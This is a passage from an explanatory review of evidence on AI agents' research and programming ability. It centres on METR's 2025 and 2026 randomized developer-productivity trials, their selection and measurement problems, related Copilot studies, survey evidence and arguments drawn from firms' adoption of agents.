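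Kirgis and colleagues read the logs to find out what had gone wrong. The agents dropped promising ideas after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. In the personas run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviewers identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

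The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in rented computers, with no human help except a fix for a bug in OpenClaw. Before the results were known, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a "Weak Accept" was 30 per cent.

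The researchers also gave the question about data to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, in case the first setup had caused the problems. The model found a better real-world data set but made many of the same mistakes, and spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) titled their summary of the study *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, though in the text they call the findings tentative. Two rejected papers are weak evidence for so broad a claim. An agent that could answer 30 per cent of such questions well enough for publication would still fail on both of two questions about half the time. The logs are better evidence than the count, because they show the same errors of judgement in both runs and in the check with a second model. But they are evidence only about the models tested. Anthropic had restricted Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI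 research, so the team could not test the company's strongest model.

The graders were not independent either. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had already chosen their own approach to each question, and they are co-authors of the study. Some of the study's lead researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. To let others check the grading, the researchers published the reviews, along with the logs for the question whose original paper is now public. For future tests, they would like the core team to include people who disagree with them.

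### Shared credit, chosen tasks and small samples

When people are allowed to help an agent, it is harder to say what the agent achieved. The agent in the App Store trial needed a person every two days on average if all five interventions count, but it looks almost independent if only the avoidable one counts. Kapoor and colleagues admit that blaming the crash on the harness was a judgement call. In the shadow evaluations, people gave the agents an extra day when the original deadline arrived and asked them to rewrite papers that were almost unreadable. If such help is recorded, readers can count it for themselves, but they still can't tell what the agent would have done without it.

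Evaluators also choose the task, and their choice can make agents look more or less capable. Someone who wants to warn Apple about spam has reason to ask an agent to build a simple app, while someone who doubts that agents can do research has reason to pick a question that took experts months to answer. Both tasks are reasonable, but neither is a random sample of programmers' or researchers' work. Repeating an evaluation later may not give a fair comparison, because agents with internet access can find solutions and hints published since the first run.

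Larger samples would help most in estimating how often agents succeed, but they are expensive. At the prices of the original runs, the 14 straight successes needed to show a success rate of at least 80 per cent would cost about $14,000 for the App Store task, $280,000 for the C compiler and $2.3 million for a port the size of Bun.

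## The 2025 randomized trial of experienced developers

Benchmarks and demonstrations test what an agent can produce, but not whether a programmer who uses one finishes sooner. METR ran a field trial in early 2025 to measure this. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that experienced developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

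### How METR ran the trial

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, including scikit-learn and GHC, a compiler for the language Haskell. On average they had worked on their project for five years. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do on their project, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR asked them to split any task that would take more than two hours. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, METR decided whether to allow AI on each task, usually by a simulated coin toss. Developers could use any AI tools or none when AI was allowed, and could not use generative AI when it was disallowed.

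One task was to fix a sentence-splitting function in stdlib, a JavaScript library for scientific computing. The function returned the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. The developer predicted that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. A coin toss assigned the task to the no-AI condition, and the fix took 24 minutes.

Developers usually recorded their screens as they worked. They submitted each change for the project's normal review, made any corrections the reviewer wanted, and reported how long they had actively worked before and after the review. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden.

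Most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cursor's agent mode could search the code, edit files and run commands, and developers used it on 55 per cent of the tasks that allowed AI. They also used chat windows and code completion, so the trial tested a mix of AI tools, not only agents.

### Randomising tasks instead of people

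Each of the 16 developers in METR's trial did some tasks with AI allowed and others without, so differences in skill and between projects largely cancel out. If METR had instead given AI to eight developers and compared them with the other eight, one unusually fast person could have changed the result. In *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, Philipp Burckhardt, one of the 16, gives the trial's design as a reason to take the result seriously despite the small number of participants.

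Developers defined the tasks before METR randomised them, and METR then timed those tasks. Counting lines of code or pull requests could have overstated the work done with AI, because a programmer using it may write longer code or divide a job into more pull requests without getting more done.

The tasks still varied in size, and by chance the AI-allowed ones were slightly harder. Developers had forecast that they would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. METR corrected for this with a regression:

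log(*T*) = *α* + *β* × *A* + *δ* × log(*F*) + *ε*

*T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if it did not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and *ε* is everything else that affected the time. In effect, the regression compares AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks that developers expected to take equally long without AI. The ratio of the time with AI allowed to the time without is *e* to the power *β*. METR found a *β* of about 0.17, which gives a ratio of 1.19. Without the correction for difficulty, the AI-allowed tasks took 34 per cent longer.

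The developers reported their own times and might have misjudged them. For the tasks with suitable recordings, METR therefore repeated the calculation using recording length. The slowdown was 25 per cent by recording length and 24 per cent by the developers' reports, so inaccurate reporting does not explain it.

### Slower, but convinced they were faster

METR also gave 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts a detailed description of the study, asked them to predict the result, and offered them money for accurate predictions. Both groups' predictions were less accurate than the developers'.

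| | Effect of allowing AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less time | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less time | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less time | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less time | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more time | 119 minutes |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2 to 39 per cent more time. It only just excludes no effect, but it is far from what anyone expected. The result is about 2.2 standard errors from no effect, about five from the estimate the developers gave afterwards, and more than eight from the economists' forecast.

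METR's researchers therefore considered presenting the trial as evidence that developers overestimate how much AI helps them, without emphasising that AI had slowed them down. The overestimate was the statistically stronger finding and seemed more likely to hold elsewhere (METR, 2025). The researchers decided to report the slowdown prominently as well because they trusted their measurement of it.

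The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long their tasks took (0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without). They overestimated how much time AI would save overall, but they had some idea of where it would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank.

Burckhardt estimated after the trial that AI had made him 20 to 30 per cent faster. He now thinks it may have helped less than he believed, or even slowed him down. He explains that seeing an agent build a working tool in seconds is memorable, while the time spent checking and correcting its work comes in small pieces that are easy to forget. Some developers also said working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem quicker than it was.

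These findings are a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. In METR's May 2026 survey of technical workers, the median answer was that AI had made them three times as fast. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group it studied, and METR suspects this is because they had earlier findings like this one in mind. The trial cannot show how inaccurate the 2026 answers are, because it involved different tools and people.

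### What might have caused the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way for ten. They describe this analysis as suggestive because many of the comparisons used only part of an already small data set.

Over-optimism about AI is one of the five likely causes of the slowdown. Developers were free to work without AI on any task, so they could have avoided the slowdown if they had known when AI was causing it. Their high expectations probably led them to keep using it.

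Two other factors are the developers' familiarity with their projects and their knowledge of them that nobody had written down. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers rated as familiar or thought they could do from memory. One developer explained that the model had no information that a particular line had to stay because of older data, and that such things were hard to convey in a prompt.

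The size of the projects and the unreliability of the AI also seem to have contributed to the slowdown. Developers complained that the AI made strange edits in unrelated parts of the code, which they had to find and remove. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of Cursor's suggestions, and most said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. In the recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all the changes and solved it by hand.

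METR considers six other explanations unlikely:

| Possible explanation | METR's evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Developers were using an unfamiliar editor | Those who used similar editors in both conditions still took 24% longer |
| Developers broke the rules or left AI unused | AI appeared in 3 of 54 recorded tasks that disallowed it, and was absent from only 16.4% of those that allowed it |
| Unfinished tasks distorted the comparison | Developers who completed all their assigned tasks still took 21% longer |
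| The measure of time was faulty | Screen recordings gave a similar result, as did extreme assumptions about tasks still awaiting review (14% and 23% longer) |
| The result depended on the statistical method | Four other methods also showed a slowdown |
| Developers used outdated models | They mostly used models that were among the best available at the time |

Some of the ten unresolved possibilities would change what the result means. Developers wrote 47 per cent more code per forecast hour when they could use AI. If that code added functionality, they spent some of the extra time on extra work. But the difference could easily be due to chance, and the code may just have been more verbose. Developers who said AI had led them to do more than the task required also slowed down less than the others.

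The order of the tasks could also have affected the results. Developers chose the order after learning which tasks allowed AI, so they might have saved those tasks for when they were tired. None reported doing this, but METR could not rule it out.

Waiting for the AI took about 4 per cent of the time on recorded AI-allowed tasks. Removing all the waiting would reduce the 119 minutes in the example to about 114, so faster responses alone would probably not have eliminated the slowdown.

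### From the result to a claim about agents

METR estimated how *permission* to use early-2025 AI tools changed the time these 16 developers spent on short tasks in code they knew well. Using the tools may have had a larger effect, because developers did not use AI on about one in six of the recorded tasks that allowed it. If the recorded tasks are typical and the whole slowdown came from tasks on which developers used AI, those tasks took about 23 per cent longer.

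Some people take the trial as evidence that agents cannot do software engineering. But the people in the trial did the engineering, often without an agent, and METR measured how long they took. An agent can be quite capable and still slow down an expert. Suppose it completes half of the tasks it attempts, and that asking it, waiting for it and checking its work take 69 minutes. An expert who could do each task in 100 minutes spends an average of 119 by trying the agent first:

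69 + 0.5 × 100 = 119

A newcomer who needs 250 minutes for the same task would spend an average of 194 minutes with the agent, a saving of 22 per cent. The agent is equally able in both cases, but it slows the expert down because the expert has less time to save.

METR acknowledges some tension between the slowdown and its earlier measurements of the tasks agents could complete. But a slowdown for experts is compatible with agents completing some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed METR's hidden tests when it worked alone on large open-source projects.

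The trial is much better evidence against the claim that AI makes every programmer faster. It also weakens any argument based on programmers' own impressions of their speed. Becker and colleagues state that they do not claim that AI slows down most developers, that it would do so in other kinds of work, or that better models or better use of the same models would not help.

### Objections to the trial

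The trial had only sixteen developers, although they did 246 tasks. METR's standard interval allows for chance variation between tasks, but applying the result to other developers also requires knowing how much developers differ. When METR allowed for this by resampling both developers and their tasks, the interval became somewhat wider. The original interval started at a slowdown of only 2 per cent, so there is real doubt about whether similar developers would be slower on average. The trial is much stronger evidence that they would not be 40 per cent faster.

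A second objection is that the developers had too little practice. Willison points out that 56 per cent of them had never used Cursor before, and suspects that AI tools have a steep learning curve. METR did find that the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI. After publication, another developer told METR that they had mistakenly under-reported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed that developer down, and including them reduced the apparent speedup for developers with more than 50 hours of experience from about 25 per cent to roughly zero.

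The other evidence on practice also gives the objection little support. AI slowed developers who already knew Cursor about as much as those who did not, and the result hardly changed when METR left out each person's first eight AI-allowed tasks. Burckhardt, who had barely used Cursor before, doubts that inexperience mattered. The trial provides very little evidence about people with hundreds of hours of practice, though. Comparing them with beginners would also be difficult, because long reliance on AI might make someone slower without it.

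Burckhardt has a different complaint, that recording his screen and tracking the time for each task kept him watching one agent at a time, even though METR let developers work on several tasks at once. He calls this "supervision mode". When the agent kept trying without progress to write a rule for checking code style, he stayed with it, but he thinks he should have started again or written the rule himself. He has since moved to Claude Code, which he leaves running in the background while he does something else. If many developers would normally have worked that way, the trial underestimated what they could gain, but background agents were much less common in early 2025.

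He also admits he was a little too eager to use AI during the study. Several other developers said that taking part sometimes led them to overuse it, though METR found no clear difference in slowdown between those who used AI normally and those who experimented or used it as much as possible. The hourly pay of $150 gave developers no reason to hurry, but METR paid the same rate whether or not AI was allowed.

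The developers worked in mature code bases they knew well, which limits where the result applies but does not make it wrong. Many programmers maintain old code they know well. Others start new projects or work in unfamiliar code, where AI may help considerably. Burckhardt's own experience suggests this, since the agent saved him several minutes of reading documentation when he needed jq, a data-handling tool he rarely uses.

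The estimated effect also varied between developers. METR estimates that AI slowed down three-quarters of them and sped up about a quarter. These individual estimates are very uncertain because each developer did only 15 tasks on average. Some of the developers who were faster with AI may have used it better, and others may just have been lucky in which of their tasks were randomly chosen to allow AI.

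The trial's age is now a more serious limitation than any of these. In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, Goedecke praised METR for testing current tools when many studies still relied on older models. But most of the work took place in February and March 2025, and METR (2026) considers the data from its follow-up trial an unreliable guide to the present effect of AI tools.

### Why earlier trials found gains

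Earlier randomized trials had mostly found that AI made programmers faster. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked developers to write a basic web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, finished 55.8 per cent faster than those without. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft Research or GitHub, which makes Copilot. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, notes that this result, from one exercise with 95 developers, became the most widely repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers. Later studies of broader groups found smaller gains. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), for example, reports that developers in a company trial were about 21 per cent faster with AI.

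Cui, Demirer and colleagues studied programmers in their ordinary jobs. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to a random group of developers before the rest. The companies designed and ran the experiments and the researchers analysed the data, according to MIT Sloan, Demirer's business school. Across 4,867 developers, access to Copilot increased completed tasks by 26 per cent, though results varied between the companies. The standard error was 10.3 points, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 per cent. *Management Science* has since published the paper as *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*.

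| | Peng and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Copilot code completion | Copilot code completion | Mostly Cursor, with agents, chat and completion |
| Work | One small program written from scratch | Ordinary work at three companies | Short tasks in mature open-source projects |
| People | 95 recruited developers | 4,867 company developers | 16 experienced contributors |
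| Chance decided | Who got AI | Who got AI | Which tasks allowed AI |
| Outcome | Time to finish | Number of completed tasks | Time to finish |
| Result | 55.8% faster | 26% more tasks | 19% more time |

Gains in completed tasks and savings in time are measured on different scales. If people work the same hours, 26 per cent more tasks means about 21 per cent less time per task, and METR's 19 per cent more time means about 16 per cent fewer tasks. After this conversion, the first result is still a speedup and METR's is still a slowdown.

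The difference in tools explains at most some of the gap. Reviewing an agent's changes to several files takes longer than rejecting a bad completion, which a programmer can do in seconds. But METR's developers also had code completion and used it on the great majority of tasks where AI was allowed. They had better models than the developers in the earlier trials, which should have helped them.

The tasks and the developers' experience probably matter more. A simple web server resembles many programs in a model's training data, and writing one doesn't require knowing an existing code base. Peng and colleagues also showed the developers the tests their program had to pass. In the company experiments, less experienced developers gained more from Copilot, which fits METR's finding that the slowdown was greatest on familiar tasks.

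Part of the 26 per cent could also come from Cui and colleagues' use of pull requests to count tasks, since developers with Copilot may have split their work into smaller pull requests. Nobody has shown that this happened on a scale that would account for the gain. Counting pull requests can also capture a benefit that METR's design leaves out, because a developer with AI may take on useful jobs they would otherwise never have started.

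## Why later productivity trials are harder to run and interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to measure how AI tools' effect on developers was changing. As in the first trial, developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in February that more and more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and concluded that the trial's data did not reliably show how AI now affects developers.

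### What the second trial found

Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial and 47 were new. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code bases. The new developers' projects were more varied than those in the first trial and included smaller and newer ones.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
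| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, notes that some people nevertheless posted about an "18% productivity boost". They took the figure for ten people and ignored both the interval and METR's warning about the data.

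The change from 19 per cent more time to 18 per cent less is about 2.3 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Better tools may have caused it, but the returning developers also had more practice with AI by then, six of the original 16 were missing, and METR had cut the pay. Relying mainly on what participants said in conversation, METR (2026) believes that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

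### Missing developers and missing tasks

The trial required people to do about half of their tasks without AI. A growing share of developers were unwilling to do that, even though they could choose the tasks and METR paid them $50 an hour. One developer from the first trial wanted to help but was torn about returning, saying, "I really like using AI!" The people who expect the most from AI are the most likely to stay away, and the trial cannot measure how much AI helps those who do.

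In METR's surveys, 30 to 50 per cent of the developers who did join said they had kept some tasks out of the random assignment because they did not want to do them without AI.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60. The whole list takes 80 hours with AI, a saving of 20 per cent. If the developer withholds 20 of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up from the trial, the remaining 80 tasks take 80 hours by hand and 70 with AI, so the trial measures a saving of 12.5 per cent. If the developer withholds all 40, the trial measures no saving.

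The random draw works as intended in this example. The 12.5 per cent is correct for the tasks the developer submitted, but too low for the developer's work as a whole. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would still be too low for their work as a whole.

One large task can affect the measured time saving more than many small ones. A participant told METR that they avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. If a developer has one such issue and 19 others that take two hours each with or without AI, AI reduces the total from 58 hours to 40, a saving of 31 per cent. If the developer withholds the large issue, the trial would measure no saving.

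### Unfinished tasks, lower pay and agents in parallel

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had assigned it to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of them. Unlike withholding tasks, this happens after random assignment, so it makes the two groups of tasks unequal. Suppose each group has nine tasks that take an hour by hand and one that takes 11 hours, and AI cuts the time for every task by 20 per cent. The average should be two hours without AI and 1.6 with it. If the developer gives up on the 11-hour task when AI is forbidden, the no-AI average falls to one hour, and AI appears to make tasks take 60 per cent longer. METR's correction for forecast time would remove much of this error, but only if the developer had foreseen that the task would be long.

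The lower pay probably made both refusals and withholding more common, since $50 an hour compensates for tedious work less well than $150. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but it can't separate the two causes in the data because pay and expectations both changed between the trials.

Timing tasks also became harder because developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited. Some told METR that they had trouble saying how long a task had taken. Suppose two tasks would each take 50 minutes by hand, and a developer gives them to two agents at the same time. Both are finished an hour later. If the developer records an hour for each, the recorded total is 120 minutes, 20 per cent more than the 100 minutes needed by hand, although the developer finished 40 minutes sooner. Recording only the minutes of active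 attention avoids that mistake, but can overstate the saving if the developer does nothing useful while waiting.

The finished work could differ too. Some developers said they wrote a different amount of documentation or tests when they had AI, or produced code of different quality. The value of an hour saved on a task depends on whether the result is better or worse.

### Whether the estimates are a lower bound

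METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. It adds that the selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, though the missing developers may include the most active AI users.

The argument depends on developers knowing where AI helps. If they withheld tasks because they wrongly expected AI to save a lot of time on them, removing those tasks would not lower the estimate. The first trial gives some support to METR's view, because AI did better on the tasks where developers expected it to help most.

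Habit may bias the estimates in the other direction, toward a larger saving. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If people have lost practice at programming by hand, their no-AI times are longer than they would have been a few years ago, and part of the measured saving comes from their dependence on AI. "Lower bound" also describes only the likely direction of the bias, and chance could still have made either estimate too high.

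In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to estimate roughly how much selection could matter. AI saved 6 per cent of the time across the whole sample, 12 per cent on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5 per cent on the rest. The developer who seemed to gain most saved an estimated 25 per cent. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the estimated overall saving to 20 per cent.

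TFD deliberately made choices that favoured a large saving, including the one-hour threshold, and does not present 20 per cent as a best guess. The saving could still be larger than that if developers withheld tasks that AI makes ten times as fast, because the sample would contain no tasks like them.

### Speed and value

Even a trial that included every task would measure only time, and time saved becomes a poor guide to value when people change what they work on. A note that METR (2026) published in May distinguishes three kinds of uplift:

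- *Uplift on old tasks* is how much faster a person could do the work they would have chosen without AI.
- *Uplift on new tasks* is how much longer the work they now choose would take without AI.
- *Uplift in value* is how much more value they produce when they are free to change their mix of tasks.

An engineer who works eight hours a day might write four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. If AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, the same work takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33 per cent. But if the engineer still spends half the day on each activity, they produce four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the uplift is 50 per cent.

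The uplift in value depends on how well extra pull requests make up for a lack of documents. METR uses this formula as an illustration:

value = √(documents × pull requests)

The value rises by 41 per cent, from 4 to about 5.7. The three measures are fairly close here, but they differ more when AI has a larger effect. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI.

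| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a low-value task that someone does only because AI has made it quick. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) give an example in *Formal Uplift*. One of them started building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Each app would once have taken months, but he had hardly ever built one before, which suggests they were not worth much to him.

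The same reasoning limits what such a task can be worth. If a person would not spend 30 hours building a dashboard without AI but will spend one hour building it with AI, the dashboard is worth between one and 30 hours of their other work. Counting it as 29 hours saved assumes a value near the top of that range. The reasoning fails if people misjudge how much AI helps them or use it because they enjoy it. METR warns that its ranking of the three measures could then reverse.

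Some of the new work is clearly useful. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of how engineers use coding agents, 44 people described work they had done in the past month only because they had an agent. A quarter of them named tasks they would otherwise have put off or given to someone else. One was a programming problem that the team would never have started without an agent, because it would have taken weeks. The respondents' estimates of time saved leave out the time their colleagues may have to spend reading what the agents produce.

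The distinction matters for METR's trials because developers choose tasks before they know whether they will have AI. METR suggests that the resulting mix of tasks lies somewhere between what developers would do without AI and what they would do with it. If so, the measured saving corresponds to neither kind of uplift.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, shows how much more a count of output can grow than the output's value. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else became faster, a standard economic model implies that total output rose to √8, or about 2.8, times its former level. Adjusting for AI's wordier code and for smaller gains on important code lowers this to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate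 is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with it. All these figures assume that researchers divide their time sensibly, and Kwa doubts that they always do.

### METR's survey

In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. One version of the value question was how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire.

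A small amount of new work can produce much of this gap. In METR's example, an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI does not help with the rest of the week's work. The calculated speed is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times normal, even if the website hardly matters. METR was surprised that the gap was not larger.

Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded. METR found other participants through its staff's contacts and on X, and paid about 70 per cent of the whole sample. People who have thought a lot about AI, or have unusual views on it, may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire.

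METR also checked the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. It thinks averages as high as the survey's are plausible, but suspects that people might have given lower answers had they thought longer.

The answers about the past are another reason for doubt. Looking back at March 2025, the median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3. Developers in METR's first trial expected about the same increase in speed at that time, but AI slowed them down.

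Working three times as fast means taking 67 per cent less time, far more than the 4 to 18 per cent reduction in the second trial. The survey covered different people, mostly different kinds of work and slightly newer tools, so the figures need not match. The trial also probably understated the time saved because it lost people who were keen on AI, while the survey may have overstated it by attracting them. The true figure for a typical developer could lie almost anywhere between the two results.

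### What other designs would repair

METR listed six ways to continue the research. Each avoids some of the trouble in the second trial and creates or keeps other problems.

| Design | What it repairs | What it worsens or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | More people accept and follow the no-AI condition | Higher cost per hour; may not resemble ordinary work |
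| Fixed tasks that researchers choose | Developers cannot withhold tasks | Leaves out developers' own choice of work and knowledge of their code |
| Randomising developers instead of tasks | Less withholding of tasks | More people may refuse to join; less precise |
| Records of ordinary use | Nobody has to give up AI | Users choose when to use AI, and nobody observes the same work without it |
| Surveys | Cheap, and can ask about value | Depend on people's guesses |
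| Tests of agents working alone | No need for human participants | Do not measure uplift |

Fixed tasks let researchers study effects that time measurements miss. Borg (2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application with AI and some without. Other developers then extended that code without AI, and the code written with AI was not significantly easier or harder to extend. This comparison would be difficult in a trial on 143 separate projects, because every developer would be extending something different.

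Researchers still have to stop the control group from using AI. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) avoided a no-AI group partly for this reason. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some had an agent that could edit their code, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot, the agent group lost most of its advantage.

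That result appeared in July 2026, but the agent ran on GPT-4.1, a much older model. The agent was also compared with a weaker form of AI, so the result cannot show how much time an agent saves someone who would otherwise use no AI. A recent publication may also cover older tools. For example, Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026), from October, covers the older company trials of Copilot.

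Randomising developers instead of tasks requires many more people, because differences in skill no longer cancel out. Suppose the standard deviation of developers' average task times is half the mean. With 57 developers split into two groups, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 26 per cent, too wide to distinguish a 20 per cent saving from none. Reducing the margin to 10 per cent would take about 400 developers. Forecasts of task length would help narrow it, as they did in METR's trials. But developers who dislike doing half their tasks without AI are even less likely to accept a trial that might forbid AI for every task.

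Observational studies avoid this problem. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), for example, uses records from 718 firms. In a much smaller observational study in February, METR (2026) used transcripts of seven staff members' work with Claude Code to estimate that the tasks would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without it. The higher figures may partly reflect people running more agents at once. METR treats the estimates as a soft upper bound on the real gain, because people choose which tasks to give the agent and some would not have been worth doing by hand.

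Paying people enough to give up AI might make the original design workable, but the price is rising because, as METR points out, trials cost more as the extra effort of working without AI grows. The median respondent to its survey said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, though METR considers this weak evidence. It suggests taking the tools away from some respondents in a future survey, which would give people a reason to answer honestly. In July, Kwa wrote that developers' preference for AI had prevented a trial, and METR does not appear to have published another one since.

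### Guidelines for new trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 recommendations, including that researchers check whether participants follow the rules, keep the model version fixed, and plan in advance which groups they will compare. It recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if AI had no effect. METR's first trial had a p-value of about 0.03, and neither group's result in the second trial met the usual threshold of 0.05.

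The paper also recommends a standard wording that gives the participants, the comparison, the size of the effect and the limits of the result. Worded this way, METR's second result would be hard to turn into a claim about all programmers. It would read roughly as follows: among 47 newly recruited open-source developers who agreed to do some work without AI, permission to use it changed the time they spent on the tasks they submitted by −4 per cent (−15 to +9), compared with forbidding it.

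Following the guidelines would not have prevented the selection in METR's trial, because monitoring can show whether participants break the rules but not which tasks they never submitted. If a six-month trial fixed the model version, its results would describe a tool that many developers had already replaced. The paper acknowledges that AI changes faster than trials can run and that nobody has yet tested whether following its guidelines improves research.

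*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) gives almost the opposite advice, arguing that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do and that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for them. METR's second trial partly supports this, since METR learned more about how developers now work from its interviews than from its estimates. But an employer cannot learn from a description whether agents cut the time a task takes by 5 per cent or 50, which is what METR set out to measure.

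## What adoption figures say about ability

Enthusiasts and sceptics both draw conclusions about agents' ability from adoption data, using premises that are often false. Enthusiasts argue that agents must work because firms pay for them, and sceptics argue that agents cannot work well because so few firms use them. Adoption data are easier to collect than trial results, and they seem to indicate ability because firms have money at stake.

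### "Firms pay for agents, so agents work"

Spelled out, the enthusiast's argument assumes that:

1. firms are paying for agents and not for some other kind of AI;
2. they use the agents for real work and not just in trials;
3. they bought the agents because they judged them able to do that work;
4. they would notice if they were wrong, and would stop paying.

Trials often count as use. Of the 20 deployments that the researchers behind *Measuring Agents in Production* studied through interviews, six were still pilots.

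Firms also buy agents for reasons other than what they can do now. If managers order their staff to use an agent every day, the records will show daily use whether or not it helps. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, suggests that senior leaders may also feel pressure to report using AI. Other firms buy agents because they expect future gains. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years, but on average they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

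A low price weakens the argument further, since a purchase shows only that the buyer expects to gain more than the price. *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (The Tribune, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of small business owners in which 73 per cent of those using AI had free tools or spent less than $100 a month. An owner who values an hour at $50 recovers $100 by saving two hours. If investors are subsidising the product, a purchase does not even show that the product is worth what it costs to run. A renewal after a large price rise is better evidence.

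The fourth premise requires firms to measure what they gain. Only 39 per cent of the surveyed teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* had compared their agent with existing software or people doing the same work, and 26 per cent said that no meaningful comparison existed. METR's first trial showed that users' impressions are a poor substitute for measurement.

### "Few firms use agents, so agents do not work"

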